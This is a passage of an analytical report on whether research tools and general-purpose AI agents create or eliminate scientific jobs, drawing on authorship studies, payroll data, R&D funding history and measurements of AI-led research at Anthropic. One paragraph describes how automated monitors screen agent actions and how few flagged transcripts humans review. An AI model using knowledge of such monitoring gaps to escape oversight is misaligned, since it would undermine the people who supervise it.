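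Papers that used AI had 5.57 authors on average, compared with 6.90 for other papers. They had 31% fewer junior scientists (1.99 compared with 2.89), which accounted for two thirds of the difference, and 11% fewer established scientists (3.58 compared with 4.01).

A field can have fewer juniors per paper and still offer as many junior places as before if it publishes more papers. At 1.99 juniors per paper, it would need 45% more. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, which would be more than enough if AI were the cause. Much of the gap probably reflects which scientists take up AI, though Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers.

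The difference in team size has the same weakness, because the comparison is between different kinds of project rather than the same project with and without AI. A study that trains a program on existing medical scans needs fewer people than one that recruits patients, whether or not AI has replaced anybody.

Junior scientists who used AI seemed more likely to become project leaders, and to do so sooner. About 45% of them went on to lead a project, compared with 40% of other juniors, and their expected time to do so was 7.3 years instead of 8.7. The difference in likelihood is uncertain, because it passed even a very loose statistical test in only four of the six fields. The difference in timing may be partly due to team size. AI teams averaged 5.6 authors and other teams 6.9, so if every paper has one leader, an author on an average AI team has a better chance of leading.

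Even if both advantages are real, they might not make up for a fall in recruitment. Suppose a field takes on 100 beginners a year and 40 of them eventually lead projects. If the field cut its intake by 31% and 45% of beginners went on to lead projects, each beginner would have a better chance, but the field would produce only 31 leaders a year. To keep producing 40, it would need about 58% of the smaller intake to succeed.

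Other results are mixed. Hao and colleagues found that the established scientists on AI papers were about 11% younger than those on other papers, while Yu found that leading authors on protein structure papers became more experienced after AlphaFold2. Most of the AI in the large study also came before language models such as ChatGPT. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites early findings on these newer tools that teams shrank among authors who are not native English speakers, but that resources moved towards larger teams. Those teams may have shrunk only because ChatGPT replaced colleagues who corrected the English.

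Authorship records cannot show whether beginners learn less. A student who leads a paper in her eighth year with the help of AI may understand either more or less than one who leads a paper in her ninth year after long hours at the bench. A proper test would compare what such students can do without AI and how often they notice its mistakes. Some routine tasks were poor training anyway. Jonathan Eisen, for example, probably lost little when a machine took over his sequencing in graduate school.

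### Young workers in the United States

Better data exist on young workers in general. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

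Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to automation and grew by 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment has not fallen. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

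The training claim predicts this pattern. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to assist them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements knowledge that comes with practice. This is close to Barley and Bechky's account of technicians' skill. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without estimating how much of it AI caused, and it shrinks when they account for other differences between occupations.

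| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Allowing for degrees reduces the estimated effect of AI the most. Something other than AI may have hurt the hiring of young graduates, in which case the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But AI is most useful in graduate jobs, so allowing for degrees could also remove part of its real effect.

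Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues, which makes hiring them less worthwhile. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this explanation on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When they examined AI exposure and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they examined the two together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

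Several other findings count against AI as the main cause. A study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). The economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

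Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, which removed only a small part of the gap they had found. They tracked how many young people were employed up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler tracked the junior share of hires up to 2025. Remote work was already common by 2022, so it does not easily explain a gap that grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, unless firms adjust their hiring slowly. It also gives no reason to expect the greatest losses where AI does the task itself. Remote work and AI probably each explain part of the fall in junior hiring, but the data do not yet show how much each contributed. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI.

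The AI-exposed occupations in these figures include customer service and software development, and researchers are a small minority of the workers. Many people start research as doctoral students on stipends, and universities admit them according to grants and teaching needs, which respond to AI differently from a company's hiring plans. The Stanford team's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that its results differ from national surveys mainly in education, health care and public administration. Universities and hospitals employ many scientists, so the payroll data are least reliable in sectors that are especially important for research.

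If laboratories have begun to take on fewer beginners, the effect on senior staff will take years to appear. At the pace Hao and colleagues measured, someone who joined a laboratory in 2026 would first lead a project in about 2033 to 2035.

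## Whether the tools caused the growth of scientific workforces

Particle physics, programming, genomics and drug research all employed more people some years after their new tools arrived than before. But research as a whole was growing over the same decades, so these fields would probably have grown somewhat without the tools.

A tool's effect on jobs is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without the tool. Researchers can't observe the second figure, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it. Growth or decline in a field's workforce therefore doesn't by itself show whether a tool created or eliminated jobs.

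### Before-and-after counts and comparison groups

Suppose a field employs 1,000 people when it adopts a tool and 1,300 five years later. Comparing only those two counts would suggest that the tool added 300 jobs. Over the same five years, a similar field without the tool grows by 40%, from 2,000 people to 2,800. If the first field would also have grown by 40% without the tool, it would have reached 1,400 people, so the tool reduced its workforce by 100.

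Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group with the tool. Here, 30% minus 40% gives an effect of −10 percentage points.

The method assumes that both fields would have grown at the same rate without the tool. If the first field's main funder had been losing interest, the field might have grown by only 20% without the tool, to 1,200 people, and the tool would then have created 100 jobs. The observed headcounts would be the same in either case. Researchers can check whether the two fields grew at the same rate before the tool arrived, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

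The comparison also fails if the tool affects the second field. For example, if the second field hired people the tool had displaced from the first, the second field would grow and the comparison would overstate the loss of jobs in the first.

There is no good comparison group for compilers, because computers became cheaper for everyone at the same time. Among the cases from science, the AlphaFold2 studies have the strongest designs, because the tool was released suddenly and helped with some proteins much more than others. But these studies mostly measure structures and papers, not jobs.

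### How much research has grown

American spending on research and development (R&D) rose from $5.2 billion in 1953 to an estimated $993 billion in 2024, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Adjusted for inflation, spending is nearly 18 times what it was in 1955.

Most of this growth kept pace with the economy. ITIF's *Federal Government's R&D Intensity Fallen by 50 Percent Since 1964* (2026) reports that R&D spending grew by only 22% relative to gross domestic product (GDP) between 1964 and 2024. If the United States had spent the same share of GDP in 2024 as in 1964, it would have spent about $814 billion, more than four fifths of the actual figure. However, research tools probably contributed to the economy's growth.

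Long-run data on the number of researchers are harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the "effective" number in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. It divides research spending by the average pay of men with degrees, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This differs from a headcount because some of the spending goes to equipment and materials.

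The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts researchers using official surveys of employers. Researchers rose from 0.8% of employment in the average member country in 2015 to 1.1% in 2024, according to OECD (2026). With technicians and support staff included, the 2024 figure is almost 1.6%. The OECD counts engineers and managers who design or oversee R&D as researchers, so its figures include many people who would not call themselves scientists.

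### Government money and growing markets

Changes in US government funding often coincided with new tools. The figures below, from NCSES, are in billions of 2017 dollars.

| Year | All federal R&D funding | Spent by businesses | Spent by universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| 1966 | 83.1 | 46.8 | 7.8 |
| 1975 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 8.6 |
| 1987 | 110.3 | 54.1 | 14.6 |
| 1998 | 94.0 | 31.5 | 21.0 |
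| 2003 | 110.6 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 148.2 | 28.3 | 45.6 |

Federal funding quadrupled between 1953 and 1966, when the United States was competing with the Soviet Union in weapons and space flight. FORTRAN and the first film-measuring machines appeared in those years. By 1975 funding had fallen by a fifth. The number of programmers barely grew between 1970 and 1973, although compilers were at least as useful as before. A before-and-after count of programmers would therefore produce very different results depending on whether it started in 1957 or 1970.

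Universities expanded over a similar period. Federal funding for their research grew nearly eightfold between 1953 and 1968, then stayed flat until 1975. Universities were also hiring people to teach a growing number of students, which created research posts for reasons that had little to do with better instruments.

Some of the genomics jobs that appeared around 2000 probably came from a larger budget at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Congress doubled that budget between 1998 and 2003, and the NIH includes the National Human Genome Research Institute, which paid for the main American sequencing centres. Federal funding for university research in all subjects rose by 52% in the same five years, but by only 6% in the next five.

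NCSES attributes the rise in total US R&D relative to GDP since 1960 mainly to companies. Federally funded R&D peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964. Across the OECD, business accounted for 73% of R&D in 2024, up from 67% in 2010, according to the OECD's 2026 release on R&D spending.

Larger markets give companies a reason to do more research even if their tools never improve. A $100 million research project that earns a dollar of profit from each customer loses money with 80 million customers and makes money with 150 million. Drug and computer companies could sell to far more people in 2000 than in 1960, which alone made many projects worthwhile.

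Changes in funding could soon have the opposite effect, making AI appear to have reduced scientific employment. Early figures from OECD (2026) show that government R&D budgets fell by more than 5% after inflation in 2025 in the nine OECD countries that had reported by March 2026, including a 7.9% cut in the United States. If laboratories employ fewer people in 2026 or 2027, someone comparing staff numbers before and after AI adoption could mistake job losses from budget cuts for an effect of AI.

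### When progress takes more researchers

Employment can also grow because research gets harder. Bloom and colleagues treat the rate of progress as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If productivity falls, maintaining the same rate of progress requires more researchers.

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Other estimates range from 8 to 26 times, depending on which of the industry's research is counted. The paper also estimates that research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

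The 18-fold estimate implies that the research needed to maintain Moore's Law doubles about every ten years. If a tool halves the labour each project takes, a chip company can maintain the same pace with half its research staff. Ten years later it needs as many researchers as it had before the tool, and after that it needs more, but in every year it needs half as many as it would have without the tool. This differs from elastic demand because the company wants the same rate of progress whatever it costs.

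The example assumes that companies treat the pace as a fixed target and adopt no further tools. In practice, chip designers kept adopting better software, so the 18-fold rise already reflects the work this software saved. Without the software, the increase might have been larger.

It is also unclear whether harder research caused the hiring. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the huge expansion of chip research may have used up the easier ideas. In that case, companies hired more people because the chip market was growing, and research productivity fell as a result.

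The finding also depends on measuring progress as percentage growth, which counts going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 as much as going from one billion to two billion. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

Benjamin Jones, whose model of bottlenecks is described earlier in this report, proposed a related explanation in 2009. He found that inventors were filing their first patents at a later age and that research teams were growing. He attributed both trends to people having to learn more before they can contribute anything new. If each person can master only part of what a project requires, the project needs more specialists.

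For example, a project that draws on six specialisms needs two people if each can master three. If it later needs twelve specialisms, it needs four people. A tool that halves everyone's hours might still leave four authors on the paper, even though they do only as much work as two full-time people. Team size can therefore grow despite automation, and author counts can fail to reflect the labour a tool has saved.

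### Two centuries of technology and jobs

In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compared occupations across the American economy from 1850 to 2020. They used a language model to list the tasks of each occupation in each decade, then measured how closely the wording of those tasks matched that of new patents. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if many patents resembled its tasks.

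Employment in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade. But among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew by 6 to 7 points more where the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks. Liu and colleagues contrast telephone operators, whose whole job could be done by automatic switching, with academic economists, who can spend the time they save on automated expense reports on other work. Sequencing technicians in a production team were more like the telephone operators, while mathematicians with computer algebra were more like the economists.

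Inventors may target occupations where workers are scarce, which would distort the comparison. To reduce this distortion, Liu and colleagues predicted patents in one technology from earlier breakthroughs in others, such as computing patents from breakthroughs in information storage, and found similar results.

NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the research, also reports that faster growth in an industry's relevant patents was associated with 8 to 11 points more employment growth over ten years. Together, these results fit the pattern in genomics, where the field grew while sequencing teams shrank. A less encouraging result for researchers is that occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained jobs before 1960 but have lost them since.

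This evidence is much broader than the history of any single tool, but only a small part of it concerns scientists. It also can't show whether technology raised or lowered total employment, because Liu and colleagues compare occupations within the same decade, which removes any effect common to all of them. Their estimates would be the same if technology had created 10% more jobs in every occupation or eliminated 10% of the jobs in each.

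### AI and the size of research teams

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, looked for an early effect of AI on scientists. He followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. He used their pre-2020 abstracts to score how much of their work was physical, such as bench work or fieldwork, and how much of it AI might be able to do. He then tested whether team sizes had changed differently for the two kinds of work as AI improved, comparing researchers within the same field.

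He found no detectable difference through December 2025. His estimate was 0.19 with a standard error of 0.26, so he could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Fourie compared whole fields and found that author counts grew faster after 2022 in those with more physical work. But those fields had already been moving towards larger teams for two decades. When he allowed for each field's own trend, the difference reversed and was too small to distinguish from zero.

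Fourie interprets the result as a baseline from before the tools were widely adopted. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, and use had begun to surge in late December 2025. Teams form months before their papers appear, so Fourie expects no visible response before the second half of 2026. He plans to repeat the test with records up to the end of 2029.

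This interpretation is reasonable for agents, although the survey covered only social scientists. It is less convincing for chatbots, which researchers had been using since late 2022. The result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots had no large effect on team size, and almost no evidence about agents. Author counts also don't show whether laboratories changed the number of projects they run, but Fourie found no clear change in papers per researcher either.

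In an apparently contrary result, *This Time Is Different* (2026) reports that papers using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT had 3.05 authors on average, compared with 4.32 for papers that worked with the underlying algorithms. But the study sorted papers by words in their titles and abstracts, so a survey of students who use ChatGPT may count as a tool paper, and a new design for an image-recognition system as an algorithm paper. Such projects would probably have different team sizes even if AI had saved no labour, so the gap is not an estimate of jobs lost.

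### Which tools and fields people remember

Even a well-designed study of one tool can mislead if the tool is unusual. People write histories of compilers and DNA sequencers because these tools succeeded and their fields became important. Suppose twenty fields adopt tools that have no effect on employment, and for unrelated reasons ten of the fields double in size and ten halve. If historians write about eight of the growing fields and two of the shrinking ones, 80% of the published cases will show growth after automation.

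It is also hard to tell whether tools caused growth because inventors tend to build them for fields where demand is already high. Physicists built film-measuring machines because unmeasured photographs were piling up, and IBM developed FORTRAN when programming was expensive and in demand. Both fields were likely to grow whether or not the tools worked. The Kinect is a better test because it was built for video games rather than to meet demand in a research field.

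Selective reporting can also exaggerate job losses. Newspapers reported the sequencing layoffs at the Broad Institute, but a laboratory that doesn't replace a retiring technician seldom makes the news.

The best remedy is to choose cases without regard to their outcomes. Liu and colleagues studied nearly every occupation in the census and found that the most exposed occupations grew more slowly than others. Bloom and colleagues worried that their case studies might be unrepresentative, so they also examined a large sample of companies and found that research productivity had fallen in more than 85% of them. No comparable survey covers the full range of research tools, including those that failed or served fields now forgotten.

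### A paper that is not evidence

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper about AI and materials scientists. It claimed measurable gains from an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Trustworthy data from inside a company would have been valuable because most other studies rely on publications.

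MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 after an internal review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and is asking for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. Neither the paper nor later work that depends on its results can therefore support any claim about AI and scientific jobs.

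## Whether the precedents apply to general-purpose AI research agents

Compilers, DNA sequencers and screening robots each took over one kind of task, and employers still needed people for the rest. A laboratory can give a general-purpose research agent the rest as well. The argument that history is therefore a poor guide has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier research tools automated narrow tasks and left the complementary work to people.
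2. Agents may also do that complementary work.
3. Agents may do the new tasks that automation creates.
4. Agents may improve faster than people can retrain.
5. Research could therefore grow enormously without sustaining human jobs.

Some scientific occupations have already lost jobs while their fields grew. For example, two institutes laid off their sequencing technicians while genomics was growing. If the argument is right, the same could happen to the scientific workforce as a whole.

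The earlier cases support the premise about narrow tools, at least for whole fields. No tool covered all the work in a field, though some covered everything a particular worker did. Even the electronic computer, which could run any program, needed somebody to write a program for each new use, which is why programming jobs multiplied. An agent can write the program itself from a description in plain English, so each new use creates much less human work.

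### Leontief's horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had in farming after tractors arrived. Before then, new technology had increased the demand for horses for decades. Railways replaced them on long journeys but brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried both from there.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Engines then took over short journeys and ploughing too, and by 1960 about three million horses remained. Extrapolating from the growth before 1900 would have produced a badly wrong forecast for the next sixty years.

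People can learn far more kinds of work than horses can. They also own property and vote, so they can share in the income from machines or restrict their use. These are good reasons to doubt that people in general will fare as horses did, but sharing in that income would not preserve research jobs.

People will always have a comparative advantage in something, but that does not guarantee that anyone will pay them a living wage for it. Horses, for example, disappeared from farms once their work was worth less than their keep. Suppose an agent can write a literature review for $10 of computing and analyse a dataset for $2, while a researcher can do five of either in a day. At any normal wage, the agent is cheaper at both. The researcher is more useful writing reviews, which saves $50 of computing a day, than analysing data, which saves $10. But no laboratory would pay her more than $50 a day,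 and if computing became ten times cheaper, the limit would fall to $5.

### How much agents do without people

The most detailed published figures are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

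Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also measures shares of work rather than jobs. If people complete 100 tasks a month and Claude then leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is 26% and no one has lost any work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in August, so they probably did some extra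 work of this kind.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, where people presumably had more to do.

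*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested less well-defined work by giving agents two research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A second model did about as well on one of the questions. The results suggest that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer. However, two cases can't establish a success rate, the judges may have preferred their own approach, and companies have since released stronger models.

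The newest outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to extracts thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents working alone.

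METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The estimated overall speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

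METR had some of the same doubts about its own figure. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Employees answered those polls with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

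Agents therefore already do some of the work that earlier tools left to people. They mostly work under supervision, and AI research suits them unusually well because nearly all of it happens on computers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

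### More code than finished software

Software developers have used agents more than most researchers have, so their output gives an early sign of where bottlenecks appear. At one firm that used AI tools, the number of pull requests, the batches of code that programmers submit for review, doubled, according to He and colleagues. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

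The two findings are compatible because, after a pull request is opened, people still have to review the code, test it and decide whether it is worth releasing. Likewise, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implies for the speed of its research, and his colleagues disagree about the answer. Suppose coding and other work each used to take half of everyone's time. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the output of both, because people could at most spend twice as long on the other work. An eightfold rise in code therefore means at least four times as much code per hour of other work. Some of that code probably tests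 ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before, and most of those ideas may be poor.

The slow releases are mildly encouraging for employment, because they suggest that human review and choice still limit the pace. But the flat downloads may mean that users don't want more software, in which case faster review would not create many jobs.

### Jones's bottlenecks and the jobs they preserve

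The model by Benjamin Jones described earlier also covers machines that take over human tasks. In his example, machines start with half of all research tasks and a third of the spending, and tasks substitute poorly for each other (θ = −1). If machines became infinitely productive and took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would progress at most 4 times as fast per dollar. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225 times as fast. However intelligent the machines are, they can't speed up research tenfold in this example until they take over about half of the human tasks.

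These limits are generous because they assume that telescopes and centrifuges also become infinitely productive. Jones expects far larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics.

Jones's model is about the speed of research, but it can also be used to estimate jobs. Suppose physical apparatus does half of the original machine tasks and never improves, while AI does the other half, plus any tasks it takes over from people, at no cost. When θ = −1, a laboratory's optimal spending on each task is proportional to the square root of the task's unit cost. With wages and the total budget fixed, the results are as follows.

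| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress | People's share of the budget | Research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 80% | Up 20% |
| 50% | 4 times | 67% | No change |
| 90% | 18 times | 29% | Down 57% |
| 99% | 33 times | 4% | Down 94% |
| 100% | 36 times | 0% | None left |

Employment rises at first, because free AI leaves more money for the tasks people still do. It returns to its original level once AI has taken over half the tasks, and then falls quickly. Bottlenecks keep progress from ever exceeding 36 times its old speed. But the main bottleneck changes from people to apparatus, so laboratories shift their spending from people to apparatus too.

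In a field with no apparatus, if AI were free, the whole budget would go to people as long as they still did any task, and employment would collapse only when AI took over the last one. This result requires AI to be extremely cheap. If AI did 99% of the tasks, it would have to be about 39,000 times as cost-effective as people for pay to remain two thirds of the budget. The model also assumes that funders keep paying for faster progress, which seems doubtful once research is 30 times as fast.

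### Experiments, computing power and responsibility

The calculation omits the labour needed to run the apparatus. People feed the mice, repair the robots and recruit the patients, so experiments will probably sustain technicians' jobs for longer than analysts' jobs. Much of this work is physical, so an agent needs a robot or a person to do it. Clinical trials also have to wait for a disease to develop or a treatment to work, and no amount of intelligence shortens that wait much.

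In AI research the main apparatus is computing power. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this view, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. A shortage of computing would slow research, but it could help preserve jobs. Agents run on the same chips as experiments, so expensive computing would make people more competitive at tasks that agents can also do.

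Somebody also has to be responsible for the results. A patient in a trial needs a doctor who can stop it, and a journal needs an author who can explain an error and face consequences for it. Laws and professional rules could preserve these roles even if agents made fewer mistakes than people. The number of jobs depends on how much the responsible person has to check. If each person can properly supervise two studies a year, a field with 1,000 studies a year needs 500 supervisors. If supervisors only sign summaries that another AI system has checked, the field might need five. Jones similarly argues that AI systems that can reliably check their own work would reduce the amount of costly human labour needed for verification.

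### Who does the new tasks

New tasks did much to sustain employment in the earlier cases. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers took over important tasks but people still did a large share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for people.

Agents have also created new work. Someone has to describe the task, choose what the agent may access and decide whether to trust the answer. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it, according to an Anthropic usage report. Those users are probably keener on agents than most programmers, but directing an agent has become a large part of some people's jobs.

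Machines have already taken over much of another new task, monitoring the agents. An automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. In the past, 30,000 agents working at once would have implied a large department of supervisors. Formal proof-checking in mathematics was similarly a new human skill that AI learned within a few years.

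Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep the tasks that need judgement. They define judgement as the ability to weigh what a possible state of the world would mean in practice and whether it would be good. It matters most where there is little data to learn from, as when a scientist chooses between two untested explanations. The two rejected results in Kirgis and colleagues' study fit this view. But Agrawal and colleagues assume rather than show that AI will lack good judgement for about ten years, and they do not rule out AI acquiring it eventually.

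The evidence on new tasks is therefore mixed. People still direct agents, but the example of monitoring shows that a new task may not become a job for people, even at first.

### Whether people can retrain in time

Agents are improving faster than universities can train people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve on the test fifteen months later, whereas a doctorate takes several times that long.

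If agents take over half of the remaining labour in a task each year, a technician who spends two years learning that task will find three quarters of the labour gone when she finishes. Output would have to quadruple over those two years to keep employment in the task level.

Forecasts based on these trends are much less certain. One extrapolation that thezvi quotes has Claude leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and approaching full automation by the end of that year. It rests on a few months of data from one company, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. But some recent expectations have been too low. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in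 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Some workers can retrain without another degree. A programmer can start directing agents within weeks while staying in the same job, and Anthropic's staff appear to have done so. People who already know a field well are best placed to do this, because they can recognise a bad result. Someone whose whole job was a routine task needs more retraining, as the sequencing technicians did.

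### When almost no human work remains

To keep employment constant, the number of projects must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is very sensitive to small differences in *a* near 100%. Increasing *a* from 50% to 51% raises the factor from 2 to 2.04, but increasing *a* from 98% to 99% raises the factor from 50 to 100.

The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, people still set the direction of research, and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would mean automating 99% or 99.9% of the work, so the amount of research would have to grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold to keep everyone employed.

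A single field might expand enough to keep its jobs, as DNA sequencing did, but research as a whole could not at today's prices. If labour is two thirds of research costs and a free tool removes 99% of the labour, each project still costs 34% of what it did. Keeping every job would require a hundred times as many projects, which would cost 34 times as much in total. American research spending would have to rise from about $1 trillion a year to $34 trillion, more than the country's GDP of roughly $29 trillion.

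If agents removed 99.9% of the labour, the elasticity of demand would have to be about 6.3 to sustain employment. Of Bessen's historical estimates, only the one for early cars was that high, and that elasticity later fell. Cheaper apparatus, faster economic growth or new human tasks would lower the elasticity required. Without them, greater demand for research could realistically sustain employment if agents removed half of the labour, but not if they removed nearly all of it.

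### Observations that would settle the open premises

The evidence supports the premises that earlier tools were narrow and that agents are improving faster than formal training can adapt. It partly supports the premise that agents can do complementary work, since they do so on well-specified tasks under supervision. It is still unknown whether they will also take over judgement and most new tasks. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release.

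A larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' test would be the best evidence on agents' judgement. Researchers in several fields could give agents a hundred unpublished questions and ask experts to assess the results without knowing which came from agents. If the experts accepted the agents' work as often as people's, and nobody had corrected it along the way, there would be much less reason to expect people to keep a lasting role in choosing and interpreting research. If agents kept failing even as their engineering improved, they would seem more likely to go on complementing researchers than replacing them.

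*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording how researchers divide their time, which would help to show who does the new tasks. The most informative figure would be how long people keep doing a task after it first appears. If people directed agents in 2026 but other agents did most of the directing by 2028, new tasks would be a poor source of lasting jobs.

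Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. This share should be read alongside total spending, because spending on people can rise even as its share falls. If a company's research budget grows from $10 billion to $40 billion while the share spent on people falls from 30% to 10%, its spending on people still rises from $3 billion to $4 billion. The argument against relying on the precedents would be much stronger if research output and total spending kept growing while spending on people and the number of researchers both fell, first in AI companies and then in fields that depend on experiments.

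## What the precedents imply for AI safety research jobs

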